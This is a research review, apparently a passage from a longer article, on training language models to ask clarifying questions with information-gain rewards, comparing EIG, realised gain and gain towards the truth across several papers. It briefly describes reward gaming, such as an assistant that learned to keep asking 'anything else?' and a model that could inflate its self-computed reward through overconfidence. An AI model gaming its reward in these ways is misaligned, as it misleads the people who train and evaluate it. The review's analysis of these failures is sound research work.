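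Intrusive questions need a penalty too, and a typical user's reaction is a poor guide to its size. Suppose 95% of travellers barely mind a question about their health, a penalty of 0.1, but 5% find it very distressing, a penalty of 10. The average penalty is about 0.6, six times what most travellers would report. With a realistic penalty, an assistant will ask about arrival times instead if it can learn the same thing that way. But if the stakes are high enough, the information will be worth more than any fixed penalty, so the assistant might ask almost anything. That may be right for a doctor, but a booking service may prefer a plain rule against certain subjects.

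The experiment with 180 people adds another cause of disagreement. The usual VoI formula assumes that a question affects the result only through its answer, but in that experiment answering questions was associated with less careful checking. Suppose one response in ten contains a mistake that causes the user a loss of 20 if they accept it. If questions raise the acceptance of such responses from 39% to 52%, the expected loss rises by 0.1 × 0.13 × 20, or 0.26, which is about half the value of the question about water. A scorer could subtract this amount, but the assistant could also reduce it by checking its response against the user's requirements, particularly in the parts it had asked about.

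Subtracting a penalty for asking cannot correct a wrong model of the user, because the value of information (VoI) is calculated from that same model. Suppose an assistant estimates that 1% of users can't eat nuts, when the true figure is 10%. It will calculate a VoI of 0.2 for asking about nuts instead of 2 and, with a penalty of 0.6, serve them without asking. A scorer that uses the same estimate will rate that choice as correct. Lee and colleagues kept their learner's character and knowledge the same throughout their main experiments, and they acknowledge that a different learner might benefit from different questions. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the learner and kept the study material the same, the exam score rose from 62% to 71% in microbiology but fell from 41% to 17% in chemistry. To find errors in a user model, researchers have to compare its predictions with real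 users' answers and with how those users' decisions turn out.

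## Does training on an information score produce better questions?

A fault in a score matters more when the score becomes a training reward. A system that picks the best of 15 drafts can only ask something its language model would have drafted anyway, but training changes what the model drafts. The kinds of questions that score well become more common, even if they score well only because of the fault. This is how an assistant learned to keep asking "anything else?" when its simulated user was too helpful. Training on a bad score may also have no useful effect. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on their flawed estimate of expected information gain (EIG), exam scores didn't rise. A measure should therefore be judged by whether training on it improves results, and not just the score.

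### Learning from pairs of questions

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi ran an early test in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model, was given eight items from two categories, such as birds and mammals, and had to identify the target by asking yes/no questions. The researchers sampled questions until one split the remaining items exactly in half, which gives an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit. They paired that question with rejected questions with an EIG below 0.8. They then trained the model on 55,000 such pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better question in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

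The cutoff was fairly coarse, so the model mainly learned to avoid early guesses and useless questions. When eight items remain, even a split of two and six has an EIG of 0.81, and the cutoff rejected only questions that singled out one item or none.

| Test items | Games won | Questions per won game | Average EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new items from the training categories | 57% → 69% | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
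| 8 everyday things, mostly from other categories | 51% → 61% | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| 8 celebrities | 71% → 72% | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| 16 items from the training categories | 44% → 51% | 9.5 → 6.3 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| 29 mixed items, some of them abstract | 17% → 31% | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

The improvement carried over to kinds of items the model hadn't trained on. In the last row, success rose while EIG fell, but that row covers only 29 games, and its EIG average includes only the games the model won (five before training and nine after).

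A second version of the model learned by imitating perfect questions, without seeing any bad ones. On new items from the training categories, its average EIG rose from 0.34 to 0.41, but its success rate fell from 57% to 47%. Someone who looked only at EIG would have concluded that both kinds of training worked.

### Computing the score only during training

BED-LLM computes the EIG of 15 drafts on every turn, which is slow. Hartmann and colleagues do this calculation during training instead, so the finished model writes its next question without it. They call this amortised experimental design because the calculation is done once, in advance.

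Their training method is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). From the same point in a game of Twenty Questions, the model continues in eight different ways. Training then favours the continuations with above-average rewards. The reward covers three questions:

reward = EIG of the first question + (r1 + 0.9 × r2 + 0.81 × r3) / 2.71

Each r is 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. Finding the answer on the third question adds about 1.8 to the reward, while the EIG can add at most 1. The researchers left the EIG out for the first half of training because the model rarely guessed and had to learn to.

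| Model and category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The trained models were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and won more often on animals but less often on plants. The larger model gained much less from training than the smaller one.

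It is unclear how much of the gain came from the EIG. The smaller model also learned to guess earlier, and the reward for correct guesses could have caused that. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work. The skill barely transferred to MediQ, a test of medical interviewing, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

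### Expected gain, realised gain and gain towards the truth

A reward can also depend on the reply. Suppose an assistant thinks a traveller is equally likely to want the morning or the evening flight, and asks, "Do you have plans in London on Friday morning?" It expects 90% of people who want the morning flight to say yes, and 10% of people who want the evening one. This traveller wants the evening flight but misreads the question and says yes, thinking of a dentist's appointment at home. The assistant's belief in the morning flight rises from 50% to 90%, so it becomes more confident in the wrong flight.

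The gain towards the truth is the logarithm of the true hypothesis's new probability divided by its old one. Here that is log2(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32 bits. The other rewards don't register the mistake:

| Reward | This reply | Average, if the assistant's 90% and 10% are right | Average, if replies are unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Realised drop in entropy | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
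| Gain towards the truth | −2.32 bits | 0.53 bits | −0.74 bits |

Expected information gain (EIG), realised gain and gain towards the truth agree on average when the assistant understands what the replies mean. When it misunderstands them, only gain towards the truth penalises the error. A model that computes its own EIG can raise its reward by becoming overconfident about how to read people's answers. Realised gain has the same weakness, including the version Yang and colleagues used to choose training questions, which measures the fall in disagreement between models. Rewarding movement towards the truth requires knowing the truth, which in practice means training with simulated users whose goals are already recorded.

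Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, tested this reward in Twenty Questions. After each answer, they measured the probability b that the model assigned to the secret word:

reward = result of the game + 0.1 × max(log(b after / b before), 0) − penalties

The penalties discourage long games, repeated questions and bad formatting. The comparison model was also trained on the result of the game and a penalty for each turn, but without a reward for changes in belief.

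| Success on 433 unseen words | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Trained on the result | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Trained on the result and gain towards the truth | 24.8% | 33.7% |

This is better evidence for an information reward than the results of Hartmann and colleagues, because the comparison model also learned from winning. The methods differed in one other way, though, since the comparison model's reward applied to the whole game, while the new reward gave separate credit to each question. The advantage carried over to other tasks. In simulated customer service, the 4B model trained with the new reward succeeded 11 percentage points more often than the one trained on results alone.

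The information reward worked only as a supplement. When Auzina and colleagues raised its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 or more, training collapsed. Setting negative gains to zero made training more stable, but it also means that if b falls from 20% to 10% and returns to 20%, the model is rewarded for the recovery without being penalized for the fall. Repeated questions became rarer during training, so there is no obvious sign that the model exploited this. *RPS* (2026) uses a related reward, scaled so that it doesn't shrink as the model gets close to the truth.

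### Questions for customers

In *Twenty Questions*, the truth is one word. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, by Deng and colleagues, applies the idea to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent uses software tools to change orders and bookings. A separate small model, the clarifier, can ask the customer a question after each tool call. Its reward is:

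reward = average log-probability of the customer's true goal after the exchange − the same average before it

The average is taken over the tokens in a written statement of the goal. In one case, a customer wants to exchange sneakers. Asking whether they still want the grey leather pair scored −0.05 because the answer added nothing. Asking how they would like to pay scored 0.65 because the reply contained a gift card number that was part of the goal.

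The researchers trained the clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, on retail tasks using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. They then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a model judge's grades | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
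| Trained on the goal's probability after the exchange | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer states everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The clarifier trained on information gain did at least as well as the one trained on a judge's grades, while asking fewer than half as many questions. But on airline tasks, the difference was fewer than five tasks out of 50. Good questions also had little room to help, because this agent failed at least 80% of the tasks even when the customer told it everything (last row).

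It is odd that rewarding the goal's probability after the exchange gave a different result from rewarding the change in that probability. DAPO compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, so the probability before the exchange is the same for all of them, and subtracting it should not change how they compare. The gap may come from how each reward treats a decision not to ask, or from chance differences between training runs. If chance can produce a gap that large, it could also explain much of the lead over the judge.

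The paper reports that the trained clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points, with 0.3 extra steps per task. However, its listed results for the five agents average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. All five agents improved, which is more convincing than any single comparison.

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested this clarifier. It again beat having no clarifier (22.9% against 17.4%), but an earlier system, Ask-before-Plan, did slightly better (23.6%). They also classified 19,022 steps in τ-bench and found that 89% of the cases of missing information concerned the world, such as whether a flight had seats left, and 11% concerned the customer's wishes. Customers often can't supply information about the world and shouldn't have to.

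Their own system therefore decides whether to ask the customer or check the records. Training rewards a question to the customer for the gain towards the true goal, and a query to the records for the gain towards the correct next action. With the rest of the system unchanged, training raised the success rate from 22.5% to 28.2%. Using an untrained model with nearly 20 times as many parameters gave 26.4%.

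### Crediting only what the user adds

Deng and colleagues' reward compares the model's belief before and after the whole exchange, including the question. A question that mentions likely details could therefore raise the probability of the goal by itself, whatever the reply. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this with a counterfactual information gain, which removes only the reply:

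gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The CIGAsk system scores the accuracy of the final answer and adds 0.3 times this gain for each question. It also adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three collections of questions, one of which, PACIFIC, is about financial tables. One request asks for an amount that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" and got nowhere. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. These are the results on PACIFIC when the researchers removed parts of the reward:

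| Reward | Answer accuracy (0–1) | Accuracy after asking | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| No bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The information reward improved the answers, but it also raised the share of clear requests that the model asked about from 17% to 26%. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, and at that rate, about 60% of the requests CIGAsk asked about would have been clear. But the same training led a different model, Gemma-2-9B, to ask about only 3% of clear requests.

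CIGAsk computes the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure stays the same during training. When the model being trained scored its own questions, accuracy fell to 0.607.

The reward also depends on the simulated user giving replies that match its assigned intent. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o in this role with a much smaller model, the replies matched in only one of eight cases they checked. Asked which expense it meant, for instance, the smaller model named research and development instead of administrative costs. With such replies, a good question earns little credit or even loses some. Accuracy after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.536.

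### Training on the result of a search

*CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) chose training questions by their effect on search results instead of by an information score. Its users are looking for a book they half remember among 1,877. For each request, GPT-3.5 drafted questions and a simulated user answered them. The researchers kept a question if its answer moved the right book into the top ten results or up by at least ten places. They then trained a small model, Flan-T5, to write questions like the ones they kept.

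| Method, after nine questions | Right book ranked first at the end | Right book ranked first at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of drafts | 42% | 65% |
| Draft with the highest EIG | 49% | 68% |
| Draft expected to change the belief most (KL divergence) | 50% | 78% |
| CLARINET | 59% | 76% |

CLARINET most often ranked the right book first at the end, while selecting questions by KL divergence was slightly more likely to rank it first at some point. Each training question had only one simulated answer, so some will have qualified by luck, but a model that learns from many examples should learn what usually works.

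Training on results fairly beat one particular EIG system here, but that doesn't show that EIG is a worse training reward, because nobody trained a model on EIG. The EIG system also relied on a small language model to predict what the user would say about each book. When Chi and colleagues tracked beliefs with explicit Bayesian updates, a single inaccurate answer could push the right book so far down that later answers didn't bring it back. Searching with a written summary of the whole conversation worked much better.

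### Side effects

Several of these papers checked for excessive or useless questions. Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with their stricter simulated user but tested it with the ordinary, more helpful one. The clarifier asked less after training even though the reward doesn't penalise asking, because a pointless exchange slightly lowers the probability of the goal. Li and colleagues found that CIGAsk sometimes answered its own question before the user could, or restated the request instead of asking anything. These failures were about twice as common without the bonus for when to ask.

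Language models answered the questions in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether people would find the trained models' questions natural, tiring or intrusive. Compound questions are a particular risk because, if each reward depends on how much the reply reveals, asking for size, colour and payment method at once can earn a higher reward than asking for any one of them. The clarifier of Deng and colleagues and CIGAsk are both instructed to ask one question at a time, and CIGAsk's simulated user reveals only one detail per reply. Neither paper counts how often the trained model still combined several requests in one question.
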